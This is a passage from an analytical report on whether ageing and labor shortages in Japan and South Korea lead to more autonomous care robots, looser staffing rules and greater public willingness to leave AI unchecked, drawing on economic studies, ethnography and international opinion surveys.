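Bed sensors, which are simple pads under the mattress, are the exception. They are a better test of AI autonomy than talking humanoid robots because they largely determine which residents a carer checks at night, and residents can be harmed if they fail. A carer can wait for an alert instead of walking along the corridor and looking into each room. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the devices reduced their visits to residents' rooms. If a sensor misses a fall, the resident may lie on the floor until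 someone happens to come.

Care-plan software deals with more serious matters, but a person still makes the decision. In Japan, programs such as SOIN suggest services for an older person and predict their effects, and a care manager then writes the plan. The public insurance system has worked similarly since it began. A computer estimates how much care each applicant needs from a standard questionnaire, and a committee of health and welfare experts confirms or changes the result. Japan introduced this arrangement when it had far more job seekers than jobs, so a labor shortage can't explain it.

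### Homes with robots employed more people

The economists Karen Eggleston, Toshiaki Iizuka and Yong Suk Lee have produced the main statistical evidence on care robots, in two studies. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) is a working paper that uses a national survey from 2017. It became the 2026 article after a fourth author joined. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) is a working paper that uses surveys the economists ran themselves in 2020 and 2022. It was published in a journal in 2025.

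#### The 2017 data

Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than similar homes without them. That doesn't prove that robots increased staffing, because a well-run home might both buy robots and attract workers, or a home might buy robots because it can't hire enough people.

To get around this, the economists used regional subsidies much as Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates. From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures paid part of the price of care robots, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) each, and the number of robots they planned to subsidize varied. Homes in prefectures that planned one subsidized robot per home were about 43 percentage points more likely to have a robot than homes in prefectures that planned none. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets and faced similar ageing, which makes other explanations for a difference in staffing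 less likely.

By this method, having a robot raised the number of care workers by 28%, the number of nurses by 39% and total staff by about 26%. All of the increase was in non-regular workers. The estimates for regular workers were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

The 28% is the best-known number in this research, but it is hard to take literally. It would mean that the average home, which had 42 care workers, hired about 12 more after buying a device with a subsidy of at most $1,000. The survey also counted workers, not hours. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that a home might have replaced each full-time worker with more than one part-timer, so the total amount of care might not have changed.

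The results also changed over time. In an early version of the project, described in an event notice from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the economists found little effect on overall staffing or wages, and higher turnover among regular care workers. In the final article, robots made managers about 26 percentage points less likely to call retention a problem, but the effect on turnover itself wasn't statistically significant. Robots probably didn't lead to job cuts in these homes, but the size of any increase in jobs is very uncertain.

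Robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22%, according to the 2021 working paper. The economists called the drop "modest but nontrivial" in the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots*, and suggested that nurses were working fewer night shifts because sensors had taken over some of the rounds. Pay for care workers barely changed, perhaps because it was already close to the legal minimum. The 2026 article leaves the wage estimates out of its main results.

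#### The 2020 and 2022 data

In the later study, the economists followed homes over time and asked which tasks the robots did. The differences in staffing were much smaller than in the earlier study. Homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute. Fewer employees quit in homes that added robots. These results are correlations, because the study had no equivalent of the subsidy comparison.

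This study also measured the quality of care, which the 2017 survey didn't. Homes with more robots tied or strapped residents down less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports a 26% drop in pressure ulcers and a 7% drop in falls at night. But robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. Lee and colleagues think that robots let carers spend more time on work that needs a human touch.

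Lee said in Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* that robots were associated with less demand for experienced staff and more demand for part-time and less experienced staff.

#### Did the shortage lead homes to buy robots?

The homes that bought robots weren't clearly the ones with the worst staff shortages. In the 2017 data, they were larger, looked after slightly frailer residents, and were more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising wages to keep staff. They also tended to be in prefectures with higher unemployment, though the populations there were older too. Similarly, the OECD found that Japanese workers in severely short-staffed companies were no more likely than others to use AI software. A home needs money and a capable manager to introduce a robot, and the worst shortages are often in homes that have neither.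 The subsidies also increased adoption, so government policy explains some of what people attribute to labor shortages.

### Why carers put the robots away

James Wright reached a much gloomier conclusion by watching carers use robots. For *Robots vs migrants?* (2019), Wright spent seven months in a public care home that he calls Sakura, which had 80 residents and 37 care staff. Almost all the residents had dementia or a serious physical disability. The home was trying out three robots: a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic baby seal called Paro, and a talking humanoid called Pepper.

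Carers disliked Hug almost at once, although about 80% of them had back pain, which should have made it the easiest robot to accept. Some residents found it uncomfortable, and carers thought it disrespectful to move older people around like goods. Carers also couldn't leave the machine in a corridor, because somebody might trip over it, so they had to fetch it for every lift and put it back afterwards.

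Residents and carers liked Paro, a robotic seal, at first. Then one man discovered the zip under its fur and kept trying to take its skin off. A woman became so attached to it that she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. Carers had to watch how people used Paro, and they often put it out of reach.

Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions on its own. Residents didn't follow it, partly because it was short and those at the back couldn't see or hear it properly. So a carer stood next to Pepper, copying its movements and repeating its words. The task had required her to talk with residents and respond to them, but now she was imitating a machine, a change Wright calls deskilling.

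The tests covered only one care home and three robot models, and took place several years before the current generation of AI. But Wright also interviewed managers, carers and robot companies elsewhere in Japan, and repeatedly heard that homes had largely stopped using their robots within a few months.

Denmark had similar experiences, although its shortage of carers has been less severe than Japan's. About one Dane in five is over 65, compared with nearly three in ten Japanese. Danish care facilities tried Telenoid, a Japanese robot that a person controls remotely, but staff rejected it because it took too much time, according to research by Christina Leeson that Wright cites. In a Danish nursing home studied by Cathrine Hasse, staff had to reorganize their routines because residents using Paro needed closer watching. Countries may try care robots without an extreme labor shortage, and carers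 may still reject a robot that adds to their work even when the shortage is extreme.

#### Robots and migrant workers

Japanese politicians promoted care robots partly to avoid bringing in foreign carers. Wright thinks robots may have the opposite effect. If Pepper leads the exercises and Hug does the lifting, carers need less skill and less Japanese, so a home can more easily employ migrants. Since robots are expensive and the care budget is limited, he expects that using them widely would require bigger homes and lower-paid staff. He considers this a bad outcome because employers could exploit such workers.

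The survey data fit part of Wright's argument. In 2017, 21% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14% of homes without them, and 41% planned to hire some, compared with 30%. Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidies to test whether robots caused this difference. They found no effect, but their margin of error, about 26 percentage points in either direction, is too wide to rule out what Wright describes. Vogt and Koenig note that many Japanese homes try several remedies for the shortage at once, including robots and foreign staff. Ambitious managers may simply be more likely to try both.

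### How both accounts can be true

The economists and Wright seem to disagree about whether care robots work because they studied different machines. The economists' statistical results depend mostly on bed sensors, which stay in place and need little attention from carers. Wright studied machines that carers had to move, explain or guard. He does not object to technology in care generally, and said that software that predicts falls, for example, could help.

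They also measured different things. The 2017 survey recorded whether a home had a robot, so a home with an unused Pepper in its storeroom would have counted. In January 2020 the economists asked more than 700 managers about lifting robots, and over 85% agreed that these reduced the physical strain on carers. At Sakura, however, the carers who did the lifting refused to use one. Because managers choose which robots to buy but carers decide whether to use them, adoption by firms can rise without workers' consent.

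The two accounts agree on staffing more than they seem to. Wright found that robots bring extra work, so homes with robots might well need more people. His argument about deskilling also fits the economists' finding that the additional jobs went to part-time and less experienced workers. Neither he nor the economists found that homes were replacing carers with machines.

Wright noticed that the carers weren't afraid of losing their jobs to robots, as the claim predicts for an occupation short of workers. They resisted the robots anyway, because the machines got in the way of good care. When they learned what the robots cost, they asked why the home didn't spend the money on their wages.

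### What older people say they want

In its 2015 robot strategy, Japan's government aimed to raise from 60% to 80% the share of people who would like to use robots when caring for someone.

In a late-2010s poll of people who might receive such care, conducted by the care company Orix Living, 13.1% of respondents wanted care from robots, 71.2% would accept it if someone recommended it, and 14.7% were opposed. Nippon.com's *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers* combined the first two groups. "Welcome" is a strong word for people who would accept robot care on a recommendation, and their answers may depend more on trust in the doctor or relative who recommends it than on their opinion of robots.

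About half of respondents said that with a robot they wouldn't have to worry about their caregiver's feelings, a reason that has little to do with labor shortages. Two-thirds of both men and women chose equipment that assists movement, while only 23% of men and 33% of women chose a health monitor. Monitoring devices are the kind nursing homes have installed most, and they also have the most autonomy.

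Chiba University's *Are We Ready for Robot Caregivers?* (2025) reports a newer survey about robots in people's own homes. The researchers approached 4,890 people and analyzed answers from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 robot developers. People under 65 were the most willing to use a robot, both for themselves and for a relative. People who followed news about robots were also more willing, and they may have been more likely to answer the survey. About 80% of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40% to 50% would share them with robotics companies.

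Older people were not the keenest on care robots in this survey, though we might expect them to be if ageing itself made a society more open to the technology. The survey covered only Japan, so it can't show whether the Japanese are more willing than people in younger countries. Neither survey asked whether a robot should act without a carer checking it. Eggleston and colleagues cite a survey of family carers in Hungary, another ageing country. Those carers wanted robots to help with moving people and calling for help in an emergency, but were more hesitant about robots feeding or washing the people they cared for.

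### South Korea's companions for people living alone

South Korea has put more effort into robots for private homes. Its local governments have given more than 10,000 older people a Hyodol, a soft, talking doll that looks like a small child. It chats, reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, and alerts a carer or social worker if it detects no movement for a long time. Many recipients live alone, and officials worry about loneliness, suicide and people dying unnoticed.

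The doll does some of the work of a visitor, but a person still has to respond to the alert. South Korea's other large program, CareCall, works similarly. An AI system made by the internet company Naver telephones older people to ask how they are, and staff review the calls and follow up on problems. In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI Leveraging Large Language Models for Public Health Intervention*, Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) observed the service and interviewed 34 users, staff and developers. They found that CareCall reduced the workload of public health staff and eased loneliness, though the chatbot had trouble meeting some users' particular health needs.

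Eggleston and colleagues cite a Korean forecast of a substantial shortage of care workers by 2028, so scarcity may be one reason for these programs. But many of the people who receive a doll or a call would otherwise have had no visitor that day, which makes the machine easier to accept than if it had replaced a nurse.

### Fewer carers in homes with sensors

The most direct evidence on human oversight comes from a change in Japan's staffing rules. Care homes normally need at least one full-time carer or nurse for every three residents who require care. Since 2024, private homes that use monitoring technology have been able to apply to lower this minimum to 0.9 for every three. A home with 60 such residents can then employ 18 carers and nurses instead of 20. If each works 40 hours a week, the average number on duty at any hour falls from 4.8 to 4.3.

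This is close to what the claim predicts. A December 2023 Cabinet Office paper begins its explanation of the plan with the worsening shortage of care workers. The idea came from the company SOMPO Care, which proposed in 2021 that homes with advanced technology should be able to operate with fewer staff.

The conditions are strict, however. Under the health ministry's notice of March 2024, a home must put a sensor in every room that detects when someone leaves the bed or is about to. Residents or their families must consent, and can ask the home to switch it off. All carers on a shift must use headsets or a similar system, and the home needs software for its care records. It must also arrange for extra staff who can arrive within about 30 minutes in an emergency.

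The home then tests the arrangement for at least three months. It keeps its normal number of staff during this time, but some of them wait in the building without working. To pass, it has to show that:

- carers spend a larger share of their time on direct care;
- residents' wellbeing hasn't declined;
- total working hours and overtime have fallen;
- carers aren't under more stress.

A home can cut staff only as far as its test results support, and it must repeat the measurements at least once a year. None of the four measurements is a count of falls or injuries. A committee that includes frontline carers reviews accidents involving the devices, but the home doesn't have to prove that residents fall no more often than before.

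#### The trials behind the rule

The government based the new ratio on trials in 17 homes. In 12 homes run by one company, the number of residents per worker rose from 2.49 to 2.88. In five homes run by three companies, it rose from 2.73 to 2.86. One set of trials lasted about five months and the other about two.

Both averages are below three residents per worker, so most of these homes still had more staff than the old rule required. Only six of the 17 ended above three, and the highest figure was 3.3. The evidence that a home can safely operate below the old minimum comes from those six homes over a few months, which is too little to detect a change in rare events such as fatal falls. SOMPO Care also gave cleaning, bed-making and meal preparation to assistants, and used equipment that let one carer, rather than two, bathe a resident, so the trials did not test sensors alone.

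#### Objections from both sides

Unions and families of people with dementia had opposed lower staffing, and the ministry tightened its plan after comments from its advisory committee. Under a draft of December 11, 厚生労働省's *第 233 回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案* (2023), a home would have failed only if residents' satisfaction or carers' stress became markedly worse. A week later the ministry had removed "markedly", so any worsening would count as a failure unless something unrelated had clearly caused it.

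Members of a government working group on deregulation called the plan too cautious. They wanted it to also cover public nursing homes, and to let homes cut staff further if new trials went well. The ministry agreed to consider other types of home once it had tested the idea in each. Yokohama's briefing for care homes still listed the special ratio in June 2026.

The rule loosens the supervision of residents and, indirectly, of the machines, because with fewer carers looking into rooms, failed sensors will be noticed less often. But this is far from letting machines run a care home. The sensor only calls for help, a person still decides what to do, and the ministry requires a long list of human checks in exchange for allowing a 10% cut in carers.

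Since 2021, Japan has allowed public nursing homes to cut night staffing by a fifth if they have sensors at every bed and headsets for all night staff. Such a home with 26 to 60 residents needs an average of 1.6 people at night instead of two, with at least one present at all times. One carer may therefore be responsible for up to 60 people for about two-fifths of the night, relying on sensors to know who needs help.

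Permission to employ fewer people only affects homes that want to do so. The government also pays homes to use the technology without cutting staff. Under the 2024 revision, homes that show good results receive a monthly bonus of 100 units per resident, worth about 1,000 yen ($7). Homes also compete partly on quality, because they can't compete on price for publicly insured care. The manager of one Japanese home that used robots told the Los Angeles Times' *Desperate for workers, aging Japan turns to robots for healthcare* (2019) that he wanted to reduce the number of residents per carer from three to 2.5.

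## Are people in ageing societies more willing to hand tasks to AI?

In three large surveys that asked the same questions about AI in old and young countries, people in India and China were much more willing to hand tasks to AI than people in Japan, South Korea or Germany. This seems to contradict the idea that ageing makes people more open to machines. But India's lead depends partly on how pollsters found people and worded the questions, and people in Japan were more willing than those in several other rich countries.

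### Who answered the surveys

The most recent survey, by the market research company Ipsos (2026), questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries online between March 20 and April 3, 2026. It sampled about 1,000 people each in Japan, India, Germany and the United States, and about 500 in South Korea. The margin of error is 3.5 percentage points for Japan and 5 for South Korea, so small differences between the two mean little. The survey also excluded people aged 75 and over, who are the most likely to need a carer.

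Ipsos warns that its samples in India, China and 13 other countries are more urban, more educated or richer than the general population. Its online survey in India therefore probably reaches few of the underemployed people who make India a labor-surplus country.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers surveys in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 28,333 adults. It interviewed people by phone in Japan, South Korea and Germany and face to face in India, Nigeria and Kenya. Only 46% of Indians had heard even a little about AI, whereas 82% in the online survey a year later said they had a good understanding of it. AI became better known in that year, but most of this gap must come from differences in who the pollsters reached.

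The third survey covers the most countries. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. The consultancy KPMG helped pay for the study. Each person answered about one kind of AI, such as AI in healthcare or in personnel decisions, so the national averages combine answers about quite different uses. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Nigerians in the sample were more urban and educated than most Nigerians.

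### Hopes and fears

The percentages below come from Ipsos.

| Share of people who | India | China | South Korea | Japan | Germany | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products | 80 | 85 | 67 | 50 | 37 | 38 |
| say AI products make them excited | 79 | 83 | 74 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| say AI products make them nervous | 63 | 40 | 40 | 31 | 41 | 64 |
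| expect AI to improve the job market | 54 | 55 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 18 |
| expect AI to make the job market worse | 26 | 25 | 55 | 31 | 48 | 55 |
| think AI is likely to replace their current job within five years | 58 | 52 | 40 | 36 | 16 | 25 |

Japan and South Korea are both short of workers, but the Japanese are less worried about AI's effect on jobs. Only 31% of them expect AI to make the job market worse, the lowest share in any rich country in the survey, and another 35% expect no change. South Koreans are as pessimistic as Americans, although South Korea's workforce is shrinking and America's isn't. Their pessimism is consistent with the dispute at Hyundai, where workers had good jobs to lose, and with the fall in jobs for young Koreans.

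Fear of losing one's job also doesn't reduce enthusiasm for AI as the claim assumes. More than half of Indians think AI will probably take their current job, compared with one German in six, yet Indians are more than twice as likely as Germans to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. One possible reason is that people with poor jobs have less to lose if those jobs disappear and more to gain if AI creates better ones. In the same survey, 63% of Indians expected AI to improve their job, compared with 30% of Germans. Indians, at least those who answer online surveys, are therefore much more open to AI than Gadkari's refusal to allow driverless cars would suggest.

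Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll that found a similar divide between rich and developing countries. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Pessimism wasn't greatest in the country with the oldest population, Japan, which was not among the five most pessimistic countries.

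### How much of India's enthusiasm is real?

Results for India were very different in the face-to-face interviews. Poushter and colleagues report that 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans, 28% of the Japanese and 16% of South Koreans. Many Indians weren't worried about AI because they hadn't heard of it. Only 16% of Indians were more excited than concerned, the same share as in Japan, while 39% felt both equally and about a quarter gave no answer.

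People in the other young countries weren't especially keen on AI either. The share who were mainly excited about it was 20% in Nigeria, 17% in Kenya and 14% in Indonesia, compared with 17% in Germany and 22% in South Korea, where populations are older.

The wording of the questions probably matters as much as the sample. Pew's interviewers asked people to choose between being more concerned, more excited or equally both. The Ipsos online survey mostly asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and in some countries people tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Two of its statements were hard to reconcile, "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work" and "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway". In India, 63% agreed with the first and 67% with the second, so roughly 30% or more must have agreed with both. The same is true in China, where the shares were 52%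 and 79%. In Japan they were 24% and 55%, which need not overlap.

This habit means that a gap of 30 or 40 points between India and Japan on an agree-or-disagree question exaggerates the difference in what people would accept. It doesn't explain the whole difference, however. When the question about the job market offered the answers "better", "worse" and "stay the same", Indians were still three times as likely as the Japanese to choose "better".

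### Letting AI do the job

Ipsos also asked how comfortable people would be if AI "primarily" did particular jobs, which is a question closer to autonomy. The first five rows below give the share who would be comfortable.

| | India | China | South Korea | Japan | United States | Germany | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking restaurant orders | 82 | 89 | 72 | 68 | 58 | 51 | 46 |
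| Diagnosing illness from symptoms | 77 | 80 | 65 | 48 | 39 | 32 | 39 |
| Recommending medical treatment | 77 | 79 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 33 | 35 |
| Helping to manage their money | 81 | 79 | 64 | 44 | 37 | 29 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 76 | 76 | 48 | 46 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| Trust AI tools, so don't check their work | 63 | 52 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 15 | 19 |
| Want companies to disclose the use of AI | 83 | 86 | 84 | 68 | 82 | 75 | 85 |

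All of these tasks except taking orders are consequential, and the results for them fit the claim better. The Japanese and South Koreans are more comfortable than the Americans, Germans and French with AI doing every one of them. This difference among five rich countries is weak evidence that East Asia's labor shortages have an effect, because Germany is older than South Korea and has its own shortages, yet Germans are among the least willing people in the survey.

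Comparing tasks within a country is another way to look for an effect of scarcity. Restaurants in Japan are short of workers, and the Japanese are about as comfortable as the average person in the survey with AI taking their order (68% against 66%), but much less comfortable with AI helping to manage their money (44% against 53%). Americans also fall further below the average on money (16 points) than on restaurant orders (8 points), so worker shortages may not explain the Japanese pattern. People in many rich countries seem to be protective of their savings regardless of such shortages.

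"Primarily" is also vague. It could describe a hospital where a doctor signs off every diagnosis the AI makes, or one with no doctors. Someone who says yes to the question hasn't necessarily agreed to remove the person who checks the AI's work.

#### Checking and disclosure

The statement about not checking AI's work is the most relevant to human oversight. In both Japan and South Korea, about a quarter of people agreed with it and about two-thirds disagreed. South Koreans are far more excited about AI than the Japanese, but no more willing to leave it unchecked. However, the statement is about people's own use of tools such as chatbots, and someone who never checks a chatbot's recipe may still want a human pilot on every plane.

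Japanese respondents agreed less often than those in other countries with most statements in the survey, whether the statements were for or against AI. They were the least likely to want companies to disclose when they use AI, the least likely to say they understood what AI is, and among the least likely to say it made them nervous. Their low support for disclosure therefore shouldn't be read as a sign that they are relaxed about AI.

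Gillespie and colleagues found that 84% of people across 47 countries would be more willing to trust an AI system if a person could correct, override or challenge its output. They also asked about other safeguards, such as monitoring for accuracy and clear accountability. On average, the safeguards would reassure 89% of people in Nigeria and Türkiye but only 69% in Japan. Nigerians were the most trusting of AI in the survey and the Japanese among the least, so people who are keen on AI still want someone to be able to stop it.

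*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public opinion, found more support for AI that assists people, for example in medical diagnosis, than for AI that replaces human judgment. If this holds in countries with labor shortages, people there may welcome software that helps one doctor see more patients but object to software that sees patients without a doctor.

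### Do older societies want fewer rules?

Gillespie and colleagues found that most people in Japan, South Korea and every other country surveyed except India think AI needs regulation. The share ranged from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. In India, 73% thought existing laws and safeguards were good enough, compared with 37% in South Korea and 23% in Japan, which tied with Finland and New Zealand for the lowest share. Only 17% of all respondents knew of any law or policy on AI in their country, so most were judging rules they didn't know about.

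In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They made people choose because people may say they want regulation without wanting to give anything up for it. To measure how much each feature affected people's choices, they randomly varied whether the proposals put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

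People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and so weak in China that it could have been due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in countries at an earlier stage of development care more about growth. That fits the results better than demography, because the preference was weaker in both China, which is ageing, and India, which is young.

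The study's seven countries did not include Japan or South Korea, but its finding on age is relevant to all ageing societies. Support for regulating AI rose with age, even when Lundgren and Tallberg compared people in the same country with similar education, income and opinions. Unless the shortage of workers changes older people's minds, an older electorate is likely to want more rules on AI.

### Ranking countries by age and willingness

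A rank correlation can show whether countries with older populations are more willing to hand tasks to AI. It compares the countries' order by age with their order by willingness. The result is +1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Neither polling organization has reported the correlations in this section, which are calculated here from the published percentages.

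The example ranks six countries by old-age dependency ratio, from highest to lowest. Japan is first, Germany second and India last. The example treats South Korea, the United States and China as tied, so each gets rank 4, the average of ranks 3, 4 and 5. For each of the two survey questions, the country with the largest share of willing people ranks first, so a positive correlation would support the claim.

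| Country | Age rank (1 = oldest) | Don't check AI's work | Rank | Product | Comfortable with AI screening applicants | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 1 | 24% | 4 | −1.25 | 46% | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 15% | 6 | −3.75 | 24% | 6 |
| South Korea | 4 | 27% | 3 | −0.25 | 48% | 3 |
| United States | 4 | 23% | 5 | +0.75 | 38% | 5 |
| China | 4 | 52% | 2 | −0.75 | 76% | 1.5 |
| India | 6 | 63% | 1 | −6.25 | 76% | 1.5 |

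The average rank is 3.5. For each country, we subtract 3.5 from its age rank and from its rank on checking, and multiply the two results. Japan gets (1 − 3.5) × (4 − 3.5) = −1.25. The six products add up to −11.5. To put this on a scale from −1 to +1, we square the differences from 3.5 and add them up for each column, which gives 15.5 for age and 17.5 for checking. We then divide by the square root of the two multiplied together:

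−11.5 ÷ √(15.5 × 17.5) = −0.70

The same calculation for screening job applicants gives a correlation of −0.65. Willingness to hand this task to AI tends to be lower in countries with older populations, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But India alone accounts for more than half of the −11.5, and its sample is mostly better-off city dwellers. With only six countries, a correlation of this size could also easily arise by chance.

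India and China are also the poorest of the six countries. Without them, the ranking on both questions is South Korea, Japan, the United States and Germany, and the correlation with age shrinks to −0.21 (−1 ÷ √(4.5 × 5)). So most of the apparent effect of age came from comparing rich countries with poorer ones.

The correlation of −0.21 is very sensitive to small differences between countries. Japan was one point above the United States and three points below South Korea on not checking AI's work, and both gaps are within the margin of error. The correlation would be −0.74 if Japan swapped places with the United States, and +0.32 if it swapped with South Korea.

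The choice of measure matters even more. The old-age dependency ratio measures how old a country's population is now, but firms and governments may care more about how fast the workforce will shrink. If a ranking by expected shrinkage put South Korea first, followed by Japan, Germany and the United States, the correlation among the four would be +0.80. Anyone with a strong opinion about the claim can therefore find a small group of rich countries and a measure of ageing that support that opinion.

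### Hope for the economy, and trust

With more countries, we can test two of the other explanations. Thirteen rich countries were in both the 2026 online survey and Pew's 2025 survey. The table compares the share of people who expect AI to improve their country's economy, the share who trust their country to regulate AI effectively, and the same two measures of willingness as before. The trust figures come from Poushter and colleagues, and the rest come from Ipsos.

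| Country | AI will improve the economy | Trust own country to regulate AI | Don't check AI's work | Comfortable with AI screening applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 39 | 55 | 27 | 48 |
| Israel | 38 | 72 | 27 | 37 |
| Japan | 24 | 41 | 24 | 46 |
| Spain | 24 | 55 | 38 | 36 |
| United States | 24 | 44 | 23 | 38 |
| Australia | 23 | 65 | 21 | 37 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 68 | 16 | 31 |
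| Sweden | 22 | 55 | 21 | 40 |
| France | 21 | 47 | 19 | 18 |
| Germany | 21 | 70 | 15 | 24 |
| Italy | 21 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Britain | 18 | 57 | 20 | 31 |
| Canada | 14 | 64 | 15 | 26 |

In countries where more people expect AI to help the economy, people also tend to be more willing to hand tasks to it. The rank correlation is 0.67 for not checking AI's work and 0.79 for letting AI screen job applicants. With 13 countries, a correlation above about 0.56 is unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the idea that people hand tasks to AI when they expect it to make the country richer, which would also explain the results for India and China. Ipsos offers a similar explanation, that people who want to change their situation are keener on AI than people who want to protect what they have. This evidence is limited because the same people answered all three questions, and someone who simply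 likes AI will say both that it helps the economy and that it should be allowed to screen applicants.

In rich countries where more people trust the government to regulate AI, fewer people are willing to leave AI unchecked (correlation −0.45) or let it screen applicants (−0.30). For example, Germans and the Dutch trust their regulators and check AI's work, while Italians do neither. Both correlations could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that trust in government makes people more relaxed about AI.

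Within a country, people who are enthusiastic about AI do tend to have more trust in their country to regulate it. Poushter and colleagues found that 52% of Japanese people who were mainly excited about AI trusted Japan to regulate it, compared with 32% of those mainly concerned. A possible explanation for the difference is that Germans trust their government on AI because they expect it to be strict.

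Gillespie and colleagues put more weight on trust. They fitted a statistical model to the answers from all 47 countries to find what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor combined confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI with the belief that current safeguards are good enough. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust in AI. The figure was 0.23 for expecting benefits, 0.11 for knowing about AI and −0.08 for worrying about its risks.

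The model also helps to explain why people in poorer countries are more willing to accept AI. In emerging economies, 84% of people accepted the use of AI at least moderately, compared with 65% in advanced ones. But once the researchers accounted for trust, expected benefits, knowledge and worries, living in an emerging economy made almost no further difference. People in Nigeria and India accept AI more because they have more confidence in the institutions behind it, expect more from it and know more about it. In emerging economies, 80% used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones, though the respondents were people who answer online surveys.

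None of this rules out an effect of labor shortages. People who have waited months for a nurse because of a shortage might expect more from AI and therefore be more willing to accept it. A model that compares people with the same expectations would not show this effect. Ageing could also mask the effect, if shortages make people more accepting of AI while the growing number of older people lowers average acceptance.

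### Changes over time in Japan

Japan's labor market has loosened since 2023, while its population has continued to age. If approval of AI depends on a tight labor market, it should have fallen over that period.

Japanese approval of AI stayed roughly steady as the labor market loosened slightly. According to Ipsos, the share of Japanese people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI was 48% in 2023, 52% in 2024, 48% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. The share who were comfortable with AI screening job applicants rose from 41% in 2025 to 46% in 2026, though a change of that size could just about be chance. This is evidence against an effect of the tight labor market, but it isn't very strong, because the market loosened only a little and AI itself changed enormously. Steady approval fits the view that long-term ageing makes people accept AI, but it fits equally well with demography having no effect.

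Gillespie and colleagues found a much larger change. The share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in late 2022 to 21% two years later. Japan and Brazil tied for the largest fall among the 17 countries included in both rounds of the survey. Japan was short of workers throughout, but the shortage wasn't enough to prevent the fall.

### Why South Koreans are keener than the Japanese

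Over the same two years, the share of South Koreans who felt excited about AI rose from 57% to 75%, the only increase among the 17 countries. Both countries are ageing and short of workers, and demography changes too slowly to explain why their opinions moved so quickly in opposite directions.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (March 2026) offers three explanations for Japan's pessimism about AI: the Japanese are pessimistic about their economy, they distrust government and business, and few of them use AI. All three fit the comparison with South Korea. In the 2026 survey, 39% of South Koreans expected AI to improve the economy, compared with 24% of the Japanese. In Pew's survey, 55% of South Koreans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 41% of the Japanese.

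The difference in experience is larger. In the 2026 survey, 75% of South Koreans but only 45% of the Japanese said that AI products had already changed their daily lives profoundly. Among people with jobs, 60% of South Koreans and 44% of the Japanese said that AI had saved them time at work in the past year. Yet Poushter and colleagues found that 53% of the Japanese had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in their survey, compared with 21% of South Koreans.

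Employers seem to explain little of South Korea's enthusiasm for AI. According to Stanford HAI, workers in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least support from their employers for learning about AI. This fits the earlier evidence that many Koreans took up AI on their own and pay for it themselves. Use and enthusiasm probably reinforce each other, though. As the Sasakawa Peace Foundation acknowledged, people who are pessimistic about AI have less reason to try it. In a Japanese government survey cited in the foundation's article, 40% of people who didn't use AI said they had no need for it.

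Age also explains part of the gap between Japan and South Korea, but contrary to the claim, older Japanese people are more concerned about AI than younger ones. Poushter and colleagues found that 38% of Japanese people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of those under 35. In South Korea, they found no clear difference between young and old. Japanese people under 50 are therefore about as unworried as South Koreans, and nearly all of the gap comes from older Japanese people.

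## Does hearing about a shortage change what people accept?

Surveying more countries wouldn't settle whether labor shortages make people more willing to accept AI, because statisticians can adjust only for differences they have thought of and measured. Comparing people within Japan has a similar weakness, since people who know a lot about the shortage of carers may also be older than average or have a sick parent.

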